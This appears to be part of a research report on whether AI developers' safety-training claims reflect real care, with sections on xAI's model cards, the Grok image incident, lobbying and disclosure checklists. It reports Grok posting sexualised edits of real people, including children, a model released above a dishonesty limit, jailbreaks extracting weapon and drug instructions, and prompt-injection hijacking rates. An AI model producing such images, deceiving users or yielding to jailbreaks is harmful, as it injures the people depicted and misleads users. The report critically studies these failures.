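Much of xAI's testing is real. The company reports how its models perform without safeguards, and it has published results that make its products look bad. In the Grok 4.1 card, it admitted an error that few people outside the company could have discovered. Its earlier tests of refusals had covered only English prompts, although it had described a set of several thousand prompts in six languages. After correcting the error, it reported that Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, compared with 0% in the Grok 4 card.

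xAI has also tied specific training methods to safety. It credits Grok 4.6's refusals to fine-tuning and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, automatic checks and model graders. Unlike a developer that only names RLHF, it reports how often the trained model complied with harmful requests (0.93%) and with a set of standard jailbreaks (0.04%). On another jailbreak test, compliance rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9%.

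Other passages suggest that nobody compared the text with the numbers. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI wrote that its safety training "is able to greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system", and it repeated the sentence in April 2026 for Grok 4.20. But Grok 4.20 did worse on AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model while it carries out a task. Attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with at most 5% for Grok 4.1. xAI may have changed how it ran the test, but it doesn't mention the difference in results.

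The Grok 4.20 card also repeats an earlier statement that the model does worse than human experts on a set of questions about genetic cloning, but the card's own table shows the model scoring 67% and the experts 60%. The copied sentence understates what the model can do in a field xAI considers dangerous.

A third example concerns training. In its frameworks, xAI says its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". But in the Grok 4 card, which has the same date as the first of those frameworks, xAI says previous generations of Grok were willing to facilitate serious crime. Both statements could be true if the tendency was weak, but someone who read only the framework would think ordinary training had made Grok safer than xAI knew it to be.

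### The sexualised images

xAI's clearest failure was in an area its model cards did not test. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the altered images publicly, and some of them showed children.

xAI had claimed safeguards against part of this. The cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both list filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI gives error rates for its filters on biology and chemistry, but none for the filter on child abuse. The biology filter missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of those that came with an attack designed to get past it, so readers had reason to doubt that the other filters were perfect. Neither card describes a safeguard specifically against sexualised images of adults who hadn't consented.

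The frameworks of the time focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But xAI had also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, saying it could watch public conversations and respond quickly to risks. The harmful images were publicly visible on X, which xAI owned. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok, for all users including paying subscribers, from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

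Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI fixed the problem immediately whenever adversarial prompts produced something unexpected. His account doesn't explain the many sexualised images of clothed adults, which users got by simply asking.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general began one two days later and soon sent xAI a demand to stop. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its platform. None of these steps was a finding that xAI had broken the law. The Commission's proceedings are the most relevant to nominal adoption because they concern what the company did before anyone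 was harmed.

xAI's later documents fill only part of the gap. The Grok 4.20 card, published three months after the incidents, mentions that Grok can generate images through a separate tool called Grok Imagine, but reports no tests of those images. For Grok 4.6, xAI reports that the model complied with 0% of requests in a child-safety test. Grok 4.6 produces only text, so the result doesn't show what an image generator would do.

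### Support for regulation

xAI has backed some binding rules. Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025, xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while objecting that other parts of the code would harm innovation. It adopted the chapter's terminology in its June 2026 framework.

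This counts somewhat in xAI's favour, because a company that wanted only to look careful would have little reason to invite regulators to check its work. It doesn't count for much, though, since supporting a bill takes little effort and companies that sell models in Europe have to deal with European rules anyway. The index's reviewers judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind conflicted with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

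### Name only, late or badly done?

The limit on dishonesty fits the description of nominal adoption well. xAI called it a criterion for deployment, released a model far above it within days, and later removed it. The company may have believed that the limit suited general assistants and not a coding tool, but it wrote no such restriction into the framework. Dishonesty matters in a coding tool too, because a programmer may rely on its report of whether a test has passed.

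The rest of xAI's testing looks more like late adoption. The company published nothing substantive when Grok 4 came out. It published a model card within days of Grok 4.1's public release, and its card for Grok 4.6 is dated the day of that model's release. The newer cards cover more kinds of harm, and outside testers confirmed xAI's findings about Grok 4.6's hacking abilities. Legal deadlines may explain some of this progress, and some of Meta's.

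Poor execution explains the English-only error and the copied sentences better than either of the other readings, since a company managing its image would be unlikely to have announced the error. Poor execution may also explain the images. But if xAI had never tested what Grok would do with photographs of real people, it had put little work into its filters where the public most needed them.

xAI's internal records could settle much of this. Dated results would show whether it tested Grok 4 before July 2025, as Hendrycks's statement implied. Messages about Grok Code Fast 1 would show whether the people who approved the release had the power to refuse. For the images, the crucial records are any tests xAI ran on edited photographs before January 2026, and what its staff did with the results. The strongest evidence of real adoption would be a release that xAI delayed or changed because of a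 bad score.

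## Have safety-training claims swayed regulators or users?

An empty safety claim does the most damage when someone acts on it. Showing that a developer used one to deflect regulation requires evidence that the developer cited its safety training to officials, that the officials relied on the claim, and that they weakened or delayed a rule as a result. A lobbying paper can prove that the developer made the claim. Proof of reliance has to come from the officials, such as meeting notes or a speech explaining a vote. The effect on the rule is the hardest to prove, because officials hear many arguments and might have made the same change without this one.

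The best-documented case involves OpenAI, a leading laboratory, and it doesn't meet all three conditions.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In 2022 European lawmakers were deciding which systems the AI Act should treat as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI didn't want the label to apply automatically to general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, describes the company's lobbying, based on documents that the European Commission released under freedom-of-information rules.

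OpenAI made its case in a seven-page paper sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI described at length how it kept people from misusing its tools. Perrigo cites a ban on generating images of specific people, notices telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and work on tools to detect AI-made images. OpenAI called its approach "industry-leading", but wrote that it feared the proposed wording would make all its general-purpose systems high risk by default despite such measures.

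Perrigo took this to suggest that OpenAI thought its safeguards should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it for an overview of how it deployed its systems safely. Either way, the company cited its safety work to officials, but none of Perrigo's examples is a training technique, although OpenAI had published its RLHF work on InstructGPT earlier that year.

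OpenAI came closer to citing safety training on 31 March 2023, when it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. According to the Commission's record, OpenAI said it could adjust the system's instructions to make ChatGPT refuse, for example, to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that users could get around such refusals with jailbreaks. The claim was at least about the model's behaviour, so officials could have checked it by trying a few jailbreaks.

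There is little evidence that officials relied on any of this. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and told them the company knew the risks and was doing all it could to reduce them. A Commission source with direct knowledge of the talks told Perrigo that the employees never said OpenAI should face lighter rules as a result. The officials' main impression was that OpenAI, like other large technology companies, feared overregulation would hold back innovation. This is one anonymous account of a meeting held before OpenAI sent its paper, but it suggests that officials remembered the argument about innovation better than the one about safety.

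OpenAI got much of what it wanted. One proposed amendment would have classified a system as high risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI recommended scrapping the amendment, and the European Parliament left it out of the text it approved in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for TIME. OpenAI had also objected to treating all uses of AI in education and employment as high risk, and Leufer thought a later exemption largely met its wishes.

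But OpenAI's specific arguments on these points had little to do with its own safeguards. It said the amendment was unnecessary because another part of the Act already required AI companies to label generated content and tell people when they were dealing with an AI. On education and employment, it said drafting a job description, or exam questions for a person to check, shouldn't count as a high-risk use. Lawmakers could accept both arguments without believing that OpenAI trained its models carefully.

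Microsoft and Google were also lobbying for lighter duties on companies that build general-purpose systems. They argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever uses AI for a high-risk purpose. So Parliament might have made the same changes even if OpenAI had never mentioned safety.

Parliament's text still regulated general-purpose models. It required developers of "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported creating a separate category for these models.

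In one request, OpenAI did cite safety as a reason for less oversight. It asked that companies be allowed to make quick safety updates to their systems without first going through a potentially lengthy official assessment. A developer that discovers a dangerous jailbreak should be able to fix it the same day, but the exception would be easy to abuse if developers alone decided which updates counted as safety fixes.

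### Arguments about openness and innovation

Other developers have relied even less on safety techniques when opposing rules. The table shows five companies' positions on the AI Act and California's SB 1047, as recorded in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

| Company | EU AI Act | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source systems | Opposed it as overly broad and a threat to innovation |
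| Google DeepMind | Opposed a high-risk label for general-purpose models, saying it would stifle innovation | Opposed it as a burden on developers that could fragment regulation |
| OpenAI | Opposed strict duties for models not adapted to a specific use | Opposed it as a threat to innovation and to American firms |
| Mistral | Called it far from ideal but "workable" | None recorded |
| Anthropic | None recorded | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support |

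The institute gives no sources for its entries on Meta's lobbying, so they are weaker evidence than the documents TIME obtained. If the entries are accurate, Meta based its case on openness and innovation. Its public statement *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (Meta, 2025) has a similar emphasis. It presents Meta's safety framework as a way to guard against the most serious risks while encouraging innovation and competition, and praises open-source AI for giving people free access to powerful technology.

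Critics of safetywashing and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, make opposite accusations. Mensch says some large companies exaggerate the existential risks of AI to attract regulations that would lock out smaller competitors. Both accusations could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times, so a critic needs to show which rule a company wanted and whom that rule would have hurt.

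Developers may avoid citing their safety training to lawmakers because lawmakers could ask why it shouldn't be legally required. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about its safeguards but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. A company that argues only about innovation or competition doesn't invite that question.

OpenAI took that safer course in a 2025 letter to California's governor. The company warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and urged the state to align its requirements with federal and international guidelines. The safety frameworks mentioned in the letter were those that the US government and its allies were developing. California passed SB 53 anyway.

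Chinese developers can influence rules more directly. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard that regulators use for security assessments, and Alibaba helped draft a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. The security standard doesn't cover frontier risks. That could just as easily reflect the government's priorities as the companies' wishes, and outsiders can't tell which without the drafting records.

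In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that OpenAI's human-feedback techniques make a model's output more acceptable and reliable without making the model safe. He says safety engineers have long known that reliable software can still be dangerous in the setting where people use it. The article accuses the British government of lending legitimacy to OpenAI's approach at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Lending it legitimacy would be a form of reliance, but the article cites no official who says human-feedback training persuaded them and identifies no rule that the government dropped because of it.

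### Public warnings and private lobbying

The institute's reviewers found that safety rhetoric outpaced conduct at xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the three, only xAI is a follower. The other two are leading laboratories, so the problem isn't limited to less careful developers.

The reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's political conduct. Hassabis has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. An industry group representing Google opposed SB 53, and another with Google as a member opposed a frontier safety bill in Illinois.

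The reviewers criticised OpenAI for changing its position on state laws and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped set up. The fund has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company doesn't directly fund any such group. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The reviewers found xAI largely silent on policy, apart from Musk's support for SB 1047.

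Some of this evidence is inconsistent. The reviewers say OpenAI opposed SB 53, for instance, but the institute's own grading sheet lists the company as having taken no public position on it. The institute also has a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns.

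The institute describes the leaders' public messages as reassuring, yet the statements it quotes from Hassabis are mostly warnings. Warnings can also improve a company's reputation, because people may trust an executive who admits the technology is dangerous, but giving a warning is different from claiming that a training method has made a product safe. The finding is a good reason not to take executives at their word, but it is weaker evidence that their words changed any official's mind.

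### What a signature buys in Europe

European officials openly give developers credit for promising to follow a voluntary code of practice. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the last applies only to the most advanced models, those that the law treats as posing systemic risk.

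The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and said when announcing the decision that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position.

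Signing the EU code of practice has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories benefit from "increased trust", and the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways and may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers also expected signatories to face smaller fines.

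This meets the condition of reliance more clearly than the OpenAI case does, since the Commission says in advance that it will treat signatories differently. But signatories keep the same legal duties, and the code gives officials specific commitments to check. The arrangement also doesn't depend on any claim about RLHF or constitutional training, so a company that had never used either could sign.

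Signatories have some room for nominal adoption. The Commission accepts that companies may need time to carry out the measures, and says it will treat those that don't implement everything immediately as acting in good faith. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. A company could therefore benefit from the extra trust before it has carried out all the measures. That is reasonable for a new code with demanding security requirements, so long as the Commission eventually checks compliance.

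A signature is also a poor guide to what a company publishes about safety. Mistral signed the whole code but came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The institute graded many things besides the code's requirements, and Meta's refusal may have had more to do with copyright or legal risk than with safety. Even so, a customer who chose Mistral over Meta because of the signature would have found much less published testing.

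In the Seoul commitments of 2024, Mistral and Z.ai both promised to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so by the time the institute gathered its evidence. The institute says that companies with no framework still received slightly higher grades on safety frameworks for signing relevant commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic". The expert reviewers apparently gave some weight to unfulfilled promises even though they had the companies' records.

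### The White House Accord

The clearest and most recent case of an official praising companies' assurances involves the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

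Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A board committee oversees the process and receives the reports.

As written, the accord is stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care was in the 1990s, because it calls for outside checks. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could choose a different auditor and standard. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might fix this.

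The companies cited planned controls and audits to the president, not training techniques. The accord mentions monitoring a model's "alignment", but it doesn't present RLHF, constitutional training or any other method as a reason to trust the model. Several signatories already had the kind of internal controls it describes, while others, such as xAI, had more left to put in place.

Trump seems to have accepted the assurances. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. He called the accord "morally binding". In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

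Trump may have favoured light regulation regardless of the companies' promises. Earlier the same day, he said that the United States shouldn't "stifle" AI with restrictions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If he already wanted companies to police themselves, their promises gave him a justification for his policy but may not have changed it.

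The accord also leaves open whether its steps will become law. Voluntary programmes have sometimes headed off regulation in other industries, and this one could too if officials cite it as a reason to drop a particular bill. It could also have the opposite effect, because lawmakers would find it easier to require audits that every large American developer has already said are critical. The outcome will be better evidence of the accord's influence on regulators than anything said at the signing.

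### Do safety claims win users' trust?

Users could be easier to persuade than officials, because few of them have staff to read a model card. The most relevant evidence is about labels showing that an AI system has passed an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about such labels. The labels increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

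This suggests that people respond to signs of safety, and care more about them when a mistake would be serious. But a certification label means that someone other than the developer has checked the product. A developer's claim to have trained a model with RLHF doesn't provide that assurance, and many people won't know what it means. The study therefore doesn't show what effect naming a technique has. It also measured what people said about hypothetical products, and someone who likes a label in a survey may still choose the cheapest chatbot.

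A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could offer people a choice between two chatbots and vary at random what they read about one of them. One group would read nothing about safety, another would read that the developer used RLHF, and a third would read the results of an independent test. If half of the first group chose the chatbot and 55% of the RLHF group did, the claim would have a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about this many people in each group:

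7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

An effect of this size would matter to a company with millions of potential customers, but a much smaller experiment could easily miss it. Comparing the RLHF group with the group that read test results would also show whether people give more weight to evidence than to the name of a method. If they don't, developers have little commercial reason to pay for the tests.

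Adoption figures are a rougher test of whether safety claims sway users. Alibaba's Qwen models made up nearly a fifth of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, although the company has published little safety documentation. Poor safety documentation evidently doesn't prevent a model from becoming popular.

Safety claims may still have some influence. Qwen models are free to download and come in many sizes, and those advantages could easily outweigh any worries about documentation. Many of the people who download them are also developers who plan to modify the model and add their own safeguards. Mistral makes this part of its defence, telling Axios that because its models are open-weight, businesses can build in the specific safety controls they need. Mistral was telling customers that much of the safety work is up to them, rather than claiming that its training had made the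 models safe.

Sometimes people trust a developer because of the rules it operates under. Lingua Sinica describes a scientist, quoted in Nature, who praised DeepSeek-R1 for coming from "the most regulated" AI company in the world. Researchers at the China Media Project then used simple jailbreaks to get instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from R1 and from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. They say this took about five minutes, and that OpenAI closed their accounts after they tried one of the same prompts. The tests were informal and had no reported success rates, so they don't show how often the models fail. The scientist's confidence came from China's reputation for strict regulation and didn't require either company to say anything about its safety training.

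## What can an outsider learn from a developer's documents?

Some passages in a model card or technical report are much better evidence of care than others. An outsider can find them by asking eight questions in order:

1. Does the developer name a safety technique?
2. Does it give the technique a safety purpose?
3. Does it describe the preference data or the principles?
4. Does it report a safety result for this particular model?
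5. Could people read that result when the model launched?
6. Does it explain how testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities?
7. Does a stated threshold connect the result to the decision to release?
8. Did anyone outside the company check the work?

A developer can answer the early questions well with little effort, but answering the later ones generally requires it to have taken some action. A "no" means only that the developer hasn't published an answer.

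### Technique, purpose and data

When a document mentions RLHF or constitutional AI, the surrounding paragraph can show whether the developer used it for safety. DeepSeek's report on V3, for instance, mentions constitutional AI but gives no safety purpose for it. The word "alignment" isn't enough to show a safety purpose either, since some developers use it to mean a pleasing style.

A useful description of the data would cover how many comparisons concerned harm, who made them, what instructions those people followed and how often they agreed. These details matter because RLHF optimises for human approval, so many of its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and urge developers who use RLHF for advanced language models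 to be open about the details of their approach to safety and the risks they anticipate, neither of which an outsider can learn from the statement "We used RLHF".

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is similarly strict in scoring 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a vague account of what its model could do. The researchers now want a list of the abilities the company specifically trained the model to have, because readers learn little from being told that a language model is capable of "text generation".

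They also ask what safety measures a company applied after pretraining, which risk each one addresses and whether it worked. Eight companies listed their measures, five matched them to risks, and three published evidence of how well the measures worked.

### What should accompany a result

When reading test results, an outsider can borrow from the STREAM standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote the standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and they expect much of it to apply to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

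Under STREAM, a developer should report the exact model version, the number of test questions and which safeguards were active. Active safeguards can cause refusals that hide a model's knowledge.

The format of a test also affects what an outsider can learn from the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology test that required picking one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so nobody hid anything. But a reader of OpenAI's report would have had no reason to think o3 was any better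 at virology than o1.

A reader can find out whether a result was available at launch by comparing the document's date with the release date and checking whether the developer added results in a later version. STREAM also calls for developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, which matters because a team that gets its results the night before a launch is unlikely to delay it.

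Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's full abilities "elicitation". It includes the prompts, the tools, the computing time and the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of attempts. With one attempt it scores 30%, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

An attacker can usually keep trying, so a score that allows several attempts may be more relevant than one that doesn't. Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticised xAI's framework, notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it for the same model to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

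A threshold sets what a developer will conclude or do when a model reaches a given score. STREAM asks developers to report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of expert skill, so the developer would have to test further. It also matters whether the developer kept to its threshold, which xAI failed to do with its limit on dishonesty.

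An outside check is more useful if the reader knows who did it, what access they had and whether they depend on the developer. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether each evaluator had financial or governance ties to them or depended on them commercially. Hazardous details can be checked without being published. STREAM lets a developer withhold them from the public if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, that publicly vouches for them.

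### How much each answer should count

Bayes' rule shows why a reader shouldn't simply count the yeses. Let p be the probability, before reading, that a developer is careful, meaning that it tests its models and lets the results affect release. Let c be the share of careful developers that publish a certain kind of statement, and d the share of careless ones that do. After finding the statement, the reader should believe:

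P(careful, given the statement) = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × d)

The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones say they use RLHF. A reader who starts at 50% should move to:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Now suppose 70% of careful developers publish safety results for the specific model at launch, and only 5% of careless ones do. The same reader should move to:

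0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 93%

The strength of a disclosure as evidence that a developer is careful depends on how much more common it is among careful developers than careless ones. Careful developers are about 1.2 times as likely as careless ones to name RLHF, and about 14 times as likely to publish results. A description of the data about harm might fall between the two. If 60% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones publish one, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a developer is careful should be 75% confident after seeing it.

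A reader would need about 15 independent statements as weak as "we use RLHF" to learn as much as from one set of results, and real statements are rarely independent. For example, a company that mentions RLHF will often also write that its model reflects human preferences, which adds almost no information.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A sceptic who thinks only 20% of developers are careful should move to 23% after reading about RLHF and to 78% after seeing results at launch.

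When few developers publish results, not publishing is only weak evidence that a developer is careless, but publishing can still be strong evidence that it is careful. If 10% of careful developers and 1% of careless ones published, a reader who initially thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful would lower that estimate to 48% if it published nothing and raise it to 91% if it published.

Nobody knows the true shares, because finding them would require knowing which developers are careful. The calculation is also about the developer, not the model. A careful company may publish an alarming result about its model, which should raise a reader's opinion of the company but lower their opinion of the model.

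### DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4

DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 came out in 2025, and their documents are strong in different areas. The table compares the two companies' disclosures on the eight questions.

| Question | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique named? | Yes, reinforcement learning with a safety reward model | Yes, a list of safety measures applied after pretraining |
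| Safety purpose? | Yes, harmlessness | Yes, measures matched to risks |
| Data or principles? | Yes, 106,000 labelled prompts | Intended behaviour described, little about training data |
| Result for this model? | Yes, in a supplement | Yes |
| Available at launch? | Apparently not | Yes |
| Elicitation described? | No dangerous-capability tests found | In part |
| Threshold tied to release? | None found | Thresholds for individual tests, but not how they combine |
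| Outside check? | No outside evaluator named | Outside evaluators named |

A reader who stopped after the question about data would probably rank DeepSeek first, because it gave the number of safety prompts, said how it labelled them and explained how the reward model used them. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for describing how its model should behave, but only 25% for explaining how it acquired training data.

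The order reverses on the later questions, where Anthropic scored 60% on disclosure about risks and 80% on safety measures, while DeepSeek scored 20% on each. Anthropic was one of four companies in the index that tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and one of three that published evidence on whether their safety measures worked. If the illustrative figures are even roughly right, test results published at release should count for more than a good description of the data.

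The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because it seems to have expanded its report after R1's release and the index may not reflect the longer version. Wan and colleagues also credit anything a company has made public, so some of Anthropic's answers may come from other documents. STREAM counts only what appears in the model report, because readers should find the evidence in one place.

Anthropic's report has large gaps by that stricter standard. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, which leaves 23 that can apply to a single test. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, the larger Claude 4 model, at least partly met 11 of the 23 for its best-documented test. Another test consisted of 33 private questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic gave no example of one. A reader can't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts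 or the very different ability to plan the steps of making a weapon. Anthropic could have printed one question with the pathogen's name blacked out.

### The leaders' missing explanations

Reed and colleagues chose the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one of the three reports, and the other seven by none. No company gave an example question, described its elicitation in full or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

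Google DeepMind's report shows how much a missing comparison can matter. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better by comparison, but the added scores still give a very different impression from steady progress between versions.

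Stein-Perlman made a more basic criticism of the three companies. He found that they published results and asserted that their models were safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have shown that it had reached that capability. Google DeepMind wrote that its model didn't yet "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, without saying how its test scores supported this. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on.

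The companies may still have been right, because a model can outscore virologists on written questions and still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory experience. Reed and colleagues also accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of applying a fixed rule, because the science of testing is young. They suggest that a company could at least publish, before testing, examples of results that would worry it, while remaining free to change its mind. Without something like this, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of the results, which is what they most need to check.

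These failings mean a leading laboratory can answer most of the eight questions well and still leave a reader unable to follow its reasoning. They also make it unfair to treat a follower's unexplained results as a sign of bad faith.

### What the three companies have changed

The three companies have improved several parts of their testing since then, according to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. OpenAI now leads on risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. The institute praises Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. It also notes that Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to third-party audits. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

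These changes deal with what the companies test and how hard they try. They do less to address Stein-Perlman's main complaint, that readers can't see how results lead to a conclusion. The institute still recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make their thresholds measurable.

It is also unclear who can act on a bad result. The institute says OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. A threshold is less informative if the company can set aside the planned response when a model crosses it, and all three companies have weakened their pledges to pause development.

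The institute graded each company's practices as a whole and didn't compare that company's latest report line by line with the one Stein-Perlman read. Its findings are therefore better evidence that testing has broadened than that explanations have improved. Readers could learn more about outside checks from the independent audits that the White House accord calls for, if the auditors publish their findings.

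### Meeting the checklist in name only

A developer could learn to satisfy the eight questions as easily as it learned to write "RLHF". McCaslin and colleagues foresaw this problem and designed STREAM partly to resist superficial compliance. They ask for details that a company can't supply with a stock phrase, such as what expertise the question writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than just whether a report describes how a test was developed.

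STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test if the report gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. Disclosure protects the public only if someone with the right expertise reads the report, and few people can judge a virology test.

Companies can raise their scores on the transparency index through disclosure alone, without making any model safer. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial results, the companies clarified, corrected or added disclosures, and the average score rose by almost 10 points out of 100. AI21 Labs gained 19. The public learned more as a result, which was the purpose of the exercise.

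Bayes' rule puts a price on this. Suppose that a standard becomes popular and half of careless developers, instead of 5%, start publishing thin results at launch in the approved format. A reader who starts at 50% and finds such results should now move only to:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) ≈ 58%

If less careful developers can easily imitate a safety document, an outsider learns barely more from it than from hearing that the developer used RLHF. To keep such documents useful as evidence, readers would have to give more weight to whatever remains hard to imitate, such as a detailed account of elicitation or a check by a body that can offend the company without serious consequences for itself.

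A developer can also lie. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A complete and well-organised report would have made the deception more convincing. A reader can't detect invented results by asking the eight questions, but may catch a careless liar by comparing documents. Such a comparison showed that xAI had copied sentences that contradicted its own tables.

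## What can an outsider learn by testing the model?

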